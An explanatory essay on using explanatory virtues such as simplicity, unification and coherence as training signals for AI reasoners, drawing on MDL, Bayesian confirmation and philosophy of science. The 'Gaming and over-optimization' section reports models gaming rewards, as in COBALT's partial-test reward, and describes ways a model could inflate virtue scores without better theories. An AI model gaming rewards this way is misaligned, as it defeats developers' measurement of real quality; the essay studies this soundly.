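# Can explanatory virtues like simplicity and unification serve as training signals for AI reasoners?

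## Explanatory virtues and what it means to train on them

An explanatory virtue is a property, other than fit to the data, that leads people to prefer one explanation to another. Several theories can often fit the same observations, and scientists then usually prefer the simpler one or the one that ties more facts together. Machine learning has mostly trained models for predictive accuracy, but some researchers now turn explanatory virtues into scores that a model learns to raise. Whether this produces better theories, or only outputs that look like better theories, depends a good deal on how designers score a virtue and on what else can raise the score.

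### Abduction and the virtues

Abduction, which philosophers also call inference to the best explanation, is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), you come into the kitchen in the morning, find a plate with crumbs and butter on it, a cup, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton, and conclude that a housemate got up in the night for a snack. The conclusion does not follow logically, since a burglar may have stopped to eat, or a housemate may have staged the scene to fool you. Without statistics on what usually causes such scenes, you choose the snack because the other explanations are contrived.

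*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, splits abduction into generating candidate hypotheses and selecting among them. Explanatory virtues matter mainly in selection, but training a model on scores for its finished hypotheses also changes which ones it generates later.

Simplicity, the most familiar virtue, has at least two senses. A theory can posit few entities, or it can be short to state, and the two often conflict. Nineteenth-century astronomers posited an unseen planet, Neptune, to explain irregularities in the motion of known planets. This added an entity but kept the laws of motion short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, which gives this example, also distinguishes counting kinds of thing from counting individual things. Neptune was another planet, not a new kind of thing. Philosophers often use "parsimony"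 to mean positing few entities. In machine learning, the word covers any simplicity measured by counting, whether of assumptions, causes, symbols or bits.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a paper on how to judge explanations of how neural networks work internally, gives three measures of simplicity: the number of entities, the description length (the number of bits needed to write the explanation in a fixed code), and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. No program can find that shortest program in every case, so a training signal must use one of the first two measures or an approximation of the third.

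Unification means explaining many different facts from the same few principles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a formula for a close relative, which they call co-explanation. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ it is

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ].

Suppose an explanation gives each of two events a probability of one half. The score is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio, the probability that both happen divided by the product of their separate probabilities. If the explanation treats the events as unrelated, both happen with probability one quarter, so the ratio is 1 and the score is zero. If it says that either both happen or neither does, both happen with probability one half, so the ratio is 2 and the score is one bit. This measure of unification averages the score over the data one would expect if the explanation were true. In an older philosophical tradition,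 a theory unifies phenomena when it reduces the number of independent assumptions they require.

Scope is the range of phenomena a theory explains, and a theory can have wide scope without unification. An almanac with a separate entry for every event, for example, has enormous scope but doesn't unify the events. In *Dimensions of Explanatory Value in NLP Models*, van Deemter (2023) defends parsimony on the same grounds, arguing that without it, a huge collection of isolated facts could count as highly explanatory.

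Coherence is how well a set of claims fit together, either logically, so that none contradicts another, or probabilistically, so that each makes the others more likely. Many authors also include fit with what people already know. The virtues can favor different explanations. Van Deemter compares two models of how speakers choose words to pick out an object in a scene. One takes two equations and the other about a page of pseudocode, but the longer model produced more human-like descriptions and, he suggests, fits better with psychologists' findings on the limits of human rationality.

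### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) distinguished two senses in which an explanation can be best. The likeliest explanation is the most probable one, and the loveliest is the one that would provide the most understanding if it were correct. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely correct but hardly explains anything. A conspiracy theory that traces every stray fact to one hidden plot would explain a great deal if it were true, but it is probably false.

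Lipton's thesis was that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. He thought a defender of the thesis had to identify the virtues, show that lovely explanations are also the ones scientists judge likely, and show that loveliness actually guides the judgement. A designer who uses simplicity as a training signal meets the third requirement automatically, because the reward makes simplicity the guide. But the signal may still fail to measure the virtue, or the virtue may not go with truth, and philosophers still dispute whether it does. A worry Lipton reported also bears on the measurement. Simplicity and unification may depend only on wording, so that the same hypothesis counts as simple in one formulation and complex in another.

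### How a virtue enters training

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, to improve some score. The most direct place to include a virtue is the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. To favor simplicity, the designer minimizes error + λ × complexity instead of prediction error alone, where λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training for accuracy. The effect of the penalty depends heavily on what the complexity term measures. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) points out that machine learning typically uses parsimony to help optimization or to keep a model from fitting noise, and seldom to organize explanatory knowledge. A penalty on a network's parameters makes the network simpler, but the explanations it writes may be as complicated as before.

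An explanatory virtue can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a program or a judge scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A reward for accuracy depends only on the final answer, so two explanations that reach the same answer get the same score. A reward for a virtue can score them differently. Similar rewards are already common for brevity. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes designs that give a point for a correct answer and a bonus for staying within a target length. These bonuses are mostly meant to save computation, and a short text can still rest on many assumptions.

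The designer can instead choose what the model learns from. The model writes many explanations, and the designer trains it further on those that score well on the virtue. The accuracy version of this rule keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, apply a selection rule inside each training step. Their system explains how one observation turned into another as a sequence of learned operations, and it makes a prediction after each one. They multiply the error after k operations by λᵏ, with λ above 1, and update the model using only the prediction with the lowest product. If λ were 1.1, an extra operation would have to cut the error by more than about 9 per cent to lower the product.

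Finally, a virtue can act as a prior, the probability a hypothesis has before anyone sees the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Judging by accuracy alone amounts to giving all hypotheses the same prior. Van Deemter treats parsimony as an unequal prior, which encodes all models in the same way and gives more probability to those with shorter encodings. A designer can build in such a prior by choosing the language in which a system states its hypotheses, since those that are shorter in that language get a higher prior probability.

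Some people think training for accuracy doesn't need help from explanatory virtues. Ilya Sutskever, a leading developer of today's language models, has argued that a network must find the rules behind a text to predict it well enough. To predict who committed the crime in a detective story, for example, it needs some grasp of facts and motives. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss this argument in *Why We Care About Understanding*, but they expect a system trained for accuracy alone to gradually become very good at prediction in a form nobody can read. They think human theories are short partly because people have to demonstrate what they know and teach it to others. Their argument is philosophical, and they ran no experiment. Baek and colleagues give a more mechanical reason to doubt that accuracy is enough. A model trained to reproduce outcomes can store "left, then down" as a single move,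 which predicts perfectly until a case requires "down" without "left".

### Minimum description length, with numbers

Minimum description length (MDL) combines simplicity and fit in one sum. It selects the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D to a reader who already has the hypothesis. That reader needs only a record of the hypothesis's errors. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any regularity in data allows a shorter description, so finding regularities is equivalent to compressing the data.

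Listing whether each of 100 seeds sprouted takes 100 bits, one per seed. A reader who already has the planting records could instead be given a rule based on soil and planting date, along with its exceptions. In this example, the rule takes 20 bits to state and is wrong about 5 seeds. Stating the number of exceptions, which could be anything from 0 to 100, takes log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 seeds out of 100, so identifying which five takes another 26.2 bits. The exceptions need no further description because the outcome is yes or no, so each is the opposite of what the rule predicts. The total is 52.8 bits. The other rows use the same arithmetic.

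| Description | Bits for the rule | Exceptions | Bits for the data, given the rule | Total | Total if rule bits count four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 0 | none | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5-bit rule | 5 | 30 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 111.3 |
| 20-bit rule | 20 | 5 | 32.8 | 52.8 | 112.8 |
| 60-bit rule | 60 | 0 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 246.7 |

The 60-bit rule is the most accurate on these 100 seeds, with no mistakes. MDL selects the 20-bit rule, because the 60-bit rule takes 40 more bits to state and saves only 26 bits of exceptions. The size of a rule's saving also indicates whether luck could explain it. Grünwald shows that a code fixed in advance compresses coin tosses by more than k bits with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The 5-bit rule saves less than 4 bits, which luck could produce up to about one time in thirteen. The 20-bit rule saves 47 bits, too many for luck to be a serious explanation.

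*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the first term of the sum as a complexity penalty. This term also acts as a prior, because a code that uses L bits for a hypothesis corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. A 20-bit rule therefore has a prior probability of about one in a million, and minimizing the total is the same as maximizing prior times fit. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly defines coherence as a sum of log-probabilities, one for each of a model's behaviours in sequence, so the most coherent set of behaviours is the one with the shortest description.

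The weak point is the figure of 20 bits, which depends on the choice of code. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another, so this choice can make the procedure arbitrary. A designer who had already seen the seeds could assign a favourite rule a single bit. Yang and colleagues add that encoding a neural network also requires rounding its parameters to some precision, and the precision chosen shifts the trade-off. Compression also doesn't guarantee insight. Queloz and Beckmann contrast Kepler, who reduced two decades of planetary records to three laws, with a stenographer who rewrites the same records in shorthand.

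### Gaming and over-optimization

The last column of the table depends on how much weight each bit of the rule gets. A designer who wants simpler theories may count each bit several times. If each bit counts four times, every rule has a higher total than the bare list, so having no theory wins. The 20-bit rule wins for any weight between about 0.65 and 3.4. Below that range the 60-bit rule wins, and above it the list does. The 5-bit rule never wins, although one might have expected a preference for simplicity to favour it. When the list wins, the theory has shrunk to zero bits and the regularity is lost. This is a small example of over-optimization, which means pushing a score so far that the quality it stands for starts to fall.

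Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it was meant to measure. *COBALT* (2026) trained language models to write programs over several attempts, at first using a reward equal to the share of tests a program passed. The models learned to keep producing partly correct programs, and *COBALT* switched to a reward with fixed stages.

Explanatory virtues seem more exposed to this than accuracy on held-out data, the observations kept back during training. A wrong prediction about a new case stays wrong however the model words it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class simplicity as a theoretical virtue, one that can be computed without looking at any data, so the model controls everything the score depends on. A model rewarded for making few assumptions can fold three of them into one noun, much as "dormitive power" does. A model rewarded for breadth can propose a hidden factor vague enough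 to cover anything, and one rewarded for coherence can produce claims that fit together perfectly but are all false.

### How far the idea has reached language models

In an April 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues still list reinforcement learning for explanatory virtues as a future direction. They found that most training for abduction teaches a model to imitate reference hypotheses, and they consider the likelihood of a hypothesis under such a model a weak sign of whether it explains well. The few reinforcement learning systems they discuss work mainly on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as links between entities. Two of these systems, RLF-KG and CtrlHGen, mostly reward hypotheses for fitting the observations. RLF-KG bases its reward on how closely the facts a hypothesis implies overlap with the observed ones. CtrlHGen uses smoother measures of overlap and adds a reward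 for meeting stated conditions.

Their proposal starts with checks that a program can run: whether the hypothesis matches a reference answer where one exists, entails or reconstructs the observation, and meets structural constraints, and whether the intermediate steps are valid. They concede that matching a reference is often too rigid, since several hypotheses may be acceptable. They would also reward hypotheses that are coherent, parsimonious, diverse and able to support informative predictions on unseen inputs. They suggest scoring individual reasoning steps as well, which shows the model more precisely where a chain went wrong. They leave open how to compute coherence or parsimony, the part of the proposal most exposed to gaming.

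The same group has since tried part of the programme. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on a reward with three equal parts: a correct final answer, the share of details in the evidence that the reasoning addresses, and whether the reasoning runs from evidence to explanation rather than backwards from an assumed answer. A larger language model scores the last two. In one of their examples, Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling, and the model must decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. The model trained on the full reward chose the penny, while a model trained on correctness alone chose the star and invented a reflection of it in the water.

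On 11 tasks outside the training set, models trained on the full reward scored on average 7.4 points higher than untrained models and 2.7 points higher than models trained on correctness alone. So correctness accounts for most of the gain, and the terms for explanatory reasoning add the rest. Better accuracy on unfamiliar tasks is some evidence that the models were not merely gaming the judge. But scores also rose on the control tasks, which don't require abduction, and this suggests that part of the improvement is in reasoning generally. Salimi and colleagues chose these two terms partly because they are harder to raise by padding and hedging than the other measures considered. Coverage of the evidence is related to scope, but neither term rewards a simpler or more unified explanation.

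## Whether simpler, unifying or coherent theories are more likely to be true

A designer who rewards simplicity or unification in order to get true theories is assuming that the virtue is a sign of truth. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote a book on Ockham's razor (the advice to prefer the theory that posits less), says the hard problem is explaining why simplicity should bear on what the world is like. He thinks it is obvious that simple theories are beautiful and easy to understand. The answers differ from virtue to virtue, and most justify something narrower than the virtue's name suggests.

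### The Bayesian penalty on flexible theories

Bayes' rule penalizes flexible theories even if the prior doesn't favor simplicity. A flexible theory allows many outcomes, and their probabilities must add up to one, so it gives each outcome less probability.

Two theories could explain a sequence of ten coin tosses. In the first, the coin is fair, so every particular sequence of heads and tails has probability 1/1,024. In the second, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, so the probability of a sequence is its average over all the biases. For a sequence with five heads, that average is 1/2,772, so the tosses favor the first theory by 2.7 to 1, even though the second includes a fair coin as one possibility. For a sequence with nine heads, the average is 1/110, which favors the second theory by more than 9 to 1, so data can outweigh the penalty for allowing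 many biases.

One objection is that the penalty comes from the spread of the prior, not from complexity itself. If the second theory put nearly all its probability on biases close to one half, it would still have an adjustable parameter but would receive almost no penalty. And the theory that the bias is exactly 0.37 has no adjustable parameter, though few people would call it simpler than the theory that the bias is one half. Bayesians can reply that a narrow prior needs a reason, and that without one the flexible theory does make less definite predictions. So a theory gains credit by making a definite prediction that comes true, as simple theories often do and some complicated ones also do.

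A second objection is that a simpler theory can be a special case of a more complex one, and a special case cannot be more probable than the general claim that includes it. For example, the claim that a coin is fair is a special case of the claim that it has some fixed probability of heads, just as a straight line is a parabola with no curvature. The Bayesian can avoid this by comparing "exactly one half" with "any other value", which do not overlap. But then one exact value gets as much prior probability as all the others together. That is reasonable for coins, because people know how mints make them, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a new law of nature.

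### Simplicity as a help to prediction

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, who pressed the logical objection, proposed to justify simplicity without priors. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994) they used a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. It estimates how well a family of curves or theories will predict new data from the same source:

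score = log-probability of the data under the best-fitting member − number of adjustable parameters,

with natural logarithms. Adjusting a parameter to noisy data always fits some of the noise. This makes the fit to the old data look too good and also makes predictions of new data a little worse. Under Akaike's assumptions the two effects add up, on average, to one unit for each parameter, so the score subtracts one unit for each.

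The coin shows how this differs from the Bayesian comparison.

| Result | Bayesian comparison | Akaike's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 10 tosses | fair coin ahead, 2.7 to 1 | fair coin ahead by 1.00 |
| 8 heads in 10 tosses | unknown bias ahead, 2.1 to 1 | unknown bias ahead by 0.93 |
| 535 heads in 1,000 tosses | fair coin ahead, 2.2 to 1 | unknown bias ahead by 1.45 |

The two methods disagree in the last row because they assess different things. The Bayesian comparison assesses which theory is more likely to be true, and it penalizes the unknown-bias theory for spreading probability over all the values that a thousand tosses have ruled out. Akaike's score estimates which theory will better predict the next tosses. An estimate of 0.535 is reasonable for that purpose, and it would predict only slightly worse than 0.5 if the coin turned out to be fair.

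On this view, simplicity helps prediction, but that doesn't show that simpler theories are more likely to be true. A scientist may be sure that no real relationship is perfectly straight and still predict best with a straight line. Forster and Sober hoped the argument would also help explain unification and the dislike of ad hoc theories. John Norton, in a chapter on *Model Selection*, doubts that it applies so widely. Akaike's result solves the problem of finding a relation obscured by random error, but the choice between Sun-centered and Earth-centered astronomy did not essentially depend on random error. Norton thinks there is no universal principle of parsimony, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the particular case. If he is right, the success of a simplicity penalty in curve fitting is not a general reason to penalize long explanations.

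### The Occam bound

Computer scientists have a guarantee for short rules that does not require noise or a prior belief in simplicity. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state a standard version. Suppose a rule is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. The probability that it nevertheless gets n random examples right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). In any code fixed beforehand, at most 2ᵏ rules have descriptions of k bits or fewer. So the probability that even one bad rule among them survives all n examples is at most 2ᵏ × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for n gives

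n = (k ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / ε.

Once n reaches that figure, a k-bit rule that fits every example has an error below ε with confidence 1 − δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, a 20-bit rule needs about 337 examples and a 200-bit rule needs about 2,830, or about 14 more for each extra bit.

The derivation works because few rules are short, so few bad ones can fit by luck, and this does not depend on nature being simple. If a designer gave the million shortest codes to a million ugly rules, any of those rules that fitted 338 random examples would have the same guarantee. As with MDL, the designer must fix the code before seeing the data.

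The bound also covers only new cases drawn at random from the same source as the old ones. Yang and colleagues trained language models on problems with nested steps in two ways. One model saw the whole transcript of its work, while the other handled each subproblem in a separate context and passed back only the answer. On problems like those in training, the model with the full transcript caught up once it had enough data. On modestly longer problems, which the bound doesn't cover, its accuracy collapsed while the other model stayed accurate. They attribute this to shortcuts in the transcript. If an intermediate value happens to equal the final answer throughout training, copying that value is a shorter rule than working out the answer. Both rules fit the training examples and satisfy the bound, but a preference for short rules favors copying, which fails on the longer problems.

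Hiding the rest of the transcript prevented the model from learning the shortcut. In effect, Yang and colleagues changed the language in which the model searched for short rules, and most of the benefit came from choosing that language well.

### Which language, and the problem of grue

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that might seem to avoid the choice. It uses a universal computer, which can run any program, and gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The prior probability of some data is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with that data, so the shortest such programs contribute most. Nobody can calculate this prior exactly, but it covers every hypothesis that a computer can express.

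Program lengths still depend on the computer. The standard answer is a theorem that, for any two universal computers, there is a constant c such that the shortest program for any output on the first is at most c bits longer than the shortest program for the same output on the second. The extra c bits hold an interpreter, a program that makes the first computer imitate the second. Since c doesn't depend on the amount of data, enough data will outweigh it.

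"Eventually" may be a long time. In a report on whether AI systems might scheme against their developers, Carlsmith notes that people often dismiss the constant, and says it is unclear to him when it matters. A rough calculation shows how it could. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, changing computers can shift a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The list of the 100 seeds took only 100 bits, so data on that scale could not correct a bad choice of computer.

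Carlsmith doesn't want to assume what he calls "simplicity realism", the view that the different measures of simplicity all imperfectly track one objective simplicity. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simpler just because it has a higher prior probability, which would make Ockham's razor true by definition and useless as advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* reviews half a dozen kinds of measure and then asks whether simplicity is a unified concept.

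The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example of how language can affect which theory seems simpler. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the two theories predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

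"Grue" is more complicated than "green" in English, because its definition mentions a date, but this isn't true in every language. Suppose a language has "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen", whose English definition is that of "grue" with blue and green swapped. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if first examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". Green would seem contrived to them, and their shortest theory would be that all emeralds are grue. Translating between the languages takes only a couple of short definitions, so the difference in length is small and well within Solomonoff's constant. But until the date arrives, no observation of emeralds can distinguish the two theories, so the choice of language alone decides between them.

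Goodman answered that people should prefer predicates with a good record in past predictions, which "green" has and "grue" lacks. Others hold that green is a natural property and grue is not, and a realist about simplicity could say the same. Either way, the justification for preferring shorter hypotheses depends on the language they are written in, and that language is good because of something people have learned or assumed about the world. This is close to Norton's position. A training signal that penalizes length therefore relies on the assumptions about the world already built into the code for writing hypotheses, and the penalty will be about as trustworthy as those assumptions.

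### Unification as evidence

Michael Friedman wrote in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people must accept as ultimate. Philip Kitcher wrote in 1981 that a theory unifies by using the same demanding pattern of argument repeatedly. Both accounts describe what unification is without settling whether a unified theory is more likely to be true.

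Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, connects the two. He replaces Friedman's count of phenomena with a question about information: if the theory is true, does learning one fact help you to anticipate the other? He measures the information that two facts e₁ and e₂ carry about each other, I(e₁, e₂), by the same log-ratio that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call co-explanation, in bits. A theory h unifies the facts to the extent that assuming h raises this quantity. The unification term is U = I(e₁, e₂ given h) − I(e₁, e₂). If the support for h is the base-2 logarithm of its probability after the evidence divided by its probability before, Bayes' rule gives

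support from both facts = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + U.

Take again two facts that always occur together if the theory is true. Each has probability 0.5 with or without the theory, and on background knowledge they look independent. Neither e₁ nor e₂ supports the theory by itself, because each is just as likely without it. But the unification term is one bit, as before, so observing both facts doubles the theory's probability. Against a single rival on which the facts are independent, the theory's odds double, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, and its probability rises from 10 per cent to about 18.

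Myrvold's main historical case is Copernicus. Mars takes 1.88 years to go around the sky and appears to reverse direction about every 2.14 years. In a basic Earth-centered system, each planet rides on its own small circle, an epicycle, and an astronomer could produce any interval between reversals by adjusting the planet's speed on that circle. In a Sun-centered system, Mars appears to reverse when the Earth overtakes it, so the 1.88-year period determines the interval between reversals, which is 1 / (1 − 1/1.88), or about 2.14 years. The historian Thomas Kuhn had pointed out that the full Copernican system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's and that both used over thirty circles. He concluded that its appeal was aesthetic. Myrvold disagrees, arguing that the match between the two figures is evidence for a Sun-centered system however many circles it needs.

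Ptolemy's actual system is a stronger rival, because it tied each epicycle to the motion of the Sun and so implied the same match. The data therefore support it as much as they support the Copernican theory. But the tie is an extra condition that nobody had much reason to expect before the observations, so Ptolemy's system starts with a lower probability than the basic Earth-centered theory. It also ends with a much lower probability than the Copernican theory, unless someone already had strong reasons to reject a moving Earth. Ptolemy thought he did, because he accepted Aristotle's physics.

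### Coincidences, common causes and surprise

Marc Lange objected that Myrvold's formula gives some theories credit too easily. *Unification and Surprise*, by Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, reports that one of his objections was that a theory that just joins two unrelated theories could gain confirmation for unifying. He also compared Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in quanta with the hypothesis that light behaves as if it did by coincidence. Both hypotheses make the phenomena informative about one another, but only Einstein's explains them.

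Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, compares three theories about two identical strings of ten coin tosses. On the one-coin theory, somebody tossed one fair coin ten times and reported the results twice. On the plain two-coin theory, the strings came from two fair coins. The lucky-match theory adds that the two coins' results happened to match. The one-coin and lucky-match theories each let you predict one string from the other, so each gains a factor of 1,024 over the plain two-coin theory. But the lucky-match theory started out 1,024 times less probable than the plain one, so its gain only brings it level. The lucky-match theory looks bad because of its low prior, so the formula for support can treat it exactly like the one-coin theory without making it credible.

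Jonah Schupbach mostly defends Myrvold's account, though he is sometimes counted among its critics. In *On a Bayesian Analysis of the Virtue of Unification* he proved that Myrvold's account and Timothy McGrew's separate account rest on the same inequality. He then examined five supposed counterexamples and argued that they help distinguish unification from other concepts. He and Myrvold both reply to Lange that the stapled theory looks like a problem only to someone who already assumes that unification must explain in order to confirm.

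The formula can also seem to give unification too little credit. *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard 2018) describes a medical example adapted from Lange. A patient has pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs, and a rash on the face. Lupus causes both. Alternatively, flu could have caused the pleuritis, and a rare condition called Bloom's syndrome could have caused the rash. Lupus is the more unified explanation, but if you assume the patient has lupus, learning of one symptom doesn't change the probability of the other. The same is true if you assume the patient has flu and Bloom's syndrome. So the formula gives neither explanation a bonus for unification.

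Blanchard attributes the unifying explanation's advantage to its prior probability. If lupus explains a patient's pleuritis, it is much more likely to explain the rash too, whereas having flu doesn't make Bloom's syndrome more likely. If three unrelated diseases each affect one person in a thousand, having any one of them is a thousand times more probable than having both of the others. But if those other two each affected one person in 20, one in 400 people would have both, and the pair would be more probable than the single disease. Myrvold makes the same point more generally and opposes any universal preference for common causes. The only maxim he defends is "Place little prior credence in things you take to be improbable", which he admits is empty.

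Castellani and colleagues think this overlooks that discovering a unified theory is itself evidence, provided that well-informed people did not expect one to exist. If hardly any unified theory could fit such different data, then finding one suggests that the true theory is unified and that the one found has few rivals. The condition also deals with conspiracy theories. If an inventive person can construct a unified story for almost any set of facts, finding one is no surprise and so is not evidence. The same may be true of a language model trained to produce unified explanations, because the better it gets at unifying anything, the less evidence each success provides.

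### Explanatory values as parts of Bayes' rule

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, extend this kind of analysis to several virtues at once. They split the logarithm of an explanation's probability, given the data, into a sum:

log P(E | data) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + theoretical values + context, plus a constant that is the same for every explanation.

Descriptiveness measures how well an explanation predicts each fact in isolation. Co-explanation is the extra credit it gets for predicting the pattern among the facts. Simplicity, unification and power are theoretical values, which belong to the prior. Unification is the co-explanation you would expect if the explanation were true, and power is the descriptiveness you would expect.

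The difference between co-explanation and unification matters when designing a reward, because co-explanation depends on the observed facts, whereas unification does not. The theory that two facts always occur together has a unification of one bit whatever is observed. If one fact then occurs without the other, the theory is false but its unification score stays the same, so a reward for unification alone would continue to favor it.

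The weight given to each virtue also matters. Each term in Bayes' rule counts once. If a designer counted the unification bit twice in the earlier example, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 4:9, giving the theory a probability of 31 per cent when the evidence warrants 18. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe some failures of human reasoning as imbalances of this kind. For instance, a conspiracy theorist may overrate co-explanation relative to simplicity, and accept a theory with many hidden causes because it connects everything.

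People can also undervalue unification. In an experiment that Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite, participants had to explain why a woman painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer the explanation that she feared staining an antique rug to the one that she was obsessive-compulsive, although the second would connect her behavior to much else.

The division between descriptiveness and co-explanation depends on how one describes the facts. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of doctors who record temperature and blood oxygen. If the doctors replaced one of these quantities with "temperature minus oxygen", an explanation could lose co-explanation and gain descriptiveness, while the sum stayed the same. If the two facts are instead reported as one combined fact, the one-bit bonus disappears because there is no second fact to be informative about, but the support for the theory is still one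 bit. Patrick bases an objection on this sort of dependence in *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue*. He argues that unification can count towards truth only if every theory unifies logically equivalent bodies of evidence equally well, and that the leading Bayesian accounts do not meet this condition. Myrvold deliberately defines his measure for a set of separate statements, so he can accept that the bonus changes with the division. But a designer who rewards the bonus alone gives the model an incentive to divide the facts in whatever way makes the bonus largest.

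### Coherence and agreeing witnesses

Myrvold's quantity I is also the logarithm of a measure that Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999 for the coherence of a set of claims. When the claims are reports from different sources, coherence can be strong evidence if each report has some credibility by itself and the reports don't depend on one another. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 per cent and ten witnesses independently assert it, each of them twice as likely to do so if it is true as if it is false. Each report doubles the odds, so they rise from 1 to 99 to 1,024 to 99, and the claim's probability reaches 91 per cent. If nine of the witnesses merely copied the first, the odds double only once and the probability reaches 2 per cent. If the witnesses would assert the claim just as readily when it was false, the probability stays at 1 per cent however well they agree.

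Even under those conditions, more coherence need not mean more probability. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, independent and equally reliable witnesses each report one claim. Let a₀ be the prior probability that all the claims are true and aᵢ the probability that exactly i of them are false. Let x be the probability that a witness asserts a false claim divided by the probability that the witness asserts a true one. For three claims, the probability that all are true after the reports is

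a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

The two sets below have the same prior probability of being entirely true and differ in how they can go wrong.

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | All true, if reports are 10 times likelier for truths | All true, if 2 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 77% | 31% |
| Set B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 79% | 27% |

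Set B is more probable than set A when the witnesses are good and less probable when they are poor, with the order switching at a ratio of six. A measure of coherence depends only on how the claims relate to one another, so it must rank the two sets the same way however good the witnesses are. Either ranking will be wrong for some witnesses. This can't happen when comparing pairs of claims with the same prior and equally good witnesses, because the pair whose claims are more likely to be both true or both false always ends up more probable. For larger sets, Bovens and Hartmann settled for a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of sets unranked.

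Erik Olsson reached a similar impossibility result in *Against Coherence* (2005). He showed that when the reliability of witnesses is itself uncertain, no informative measure of coherence can guarantee that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, other things being equal. For example, two witnesses to a crime might each have a 20 per cent chance of knowing the culprit, and otherwise name a suspect at random. All suspects are equally likely to be guilty at first. If both witnesses name the same person, the probability that they are right is 69 per cent with two suspects, 56 per cent with five and 87 per cent with a hundred. A larger pool makes any one suspect less likely to be guilty, but it also makes an accidental match rarer. By Shogenji's measure, the coherence of the two reports rises from 2 to 5 to 100, while the probability that they are true falls and then rises.

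These theorems show that greater coherence does not guarantee a higher probability of truth, but coherence could still be useful on average. The requirement that reports be independent and have some initial credibility is the more serious obstacle for machine learning. Answers from one language model all come from the same parameters, so a single learned error can produce many answers that agree.

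### Van Fraassen's objection and the realist answer

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen held that simplicity, unity and explanatory power are pragmatic virtues, which give people reasons to use a theory but not to believe it. A theory that explains the observations usually makes more claims than a theory that only describes them, and adding claims can never make a theory more probable.

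In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen attacked the idea that a good explanation deserves a bonus beyond what Bayes' rule gives it. Someone who plans to award the bonus can lose money for certain. Before the evidence comes in, a person who counts the unification bit twice will agree to sell a one-dollar bet on the theory for 18 cents, on condition that both facts occur. If both do occur, they will buy the same bet back for 31 cents, losing 13 cents whether or not the theory is true. By adding a side bet on whether both facts will occur, an opponent can spread this loss so that the person loses about 3 cents in every case.

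Realists can reply to the first argument that scientists mostly compare explanations with rival explanations. The Sun-centered and Earth-centered systems contradict each other, so neither is the other with claims added, and logic alone doesn't determine which is more probable. Myrvold agrees with van Fraassen that there is no room for the bonus, but he denies that this makes unification merely pragmatic, since the unification term is already part of what the evidence contributes. Votsis (2015), in *Unification*, also rejects the pragmatic view and offers his own measure, based on how evidence for one part of a hypothesis bears on the rest. In *Putting explanation back into “inference to the best explanation”*, Lange argues against a common strategy for fitting inference to the best explanation into a Bayesian framework.

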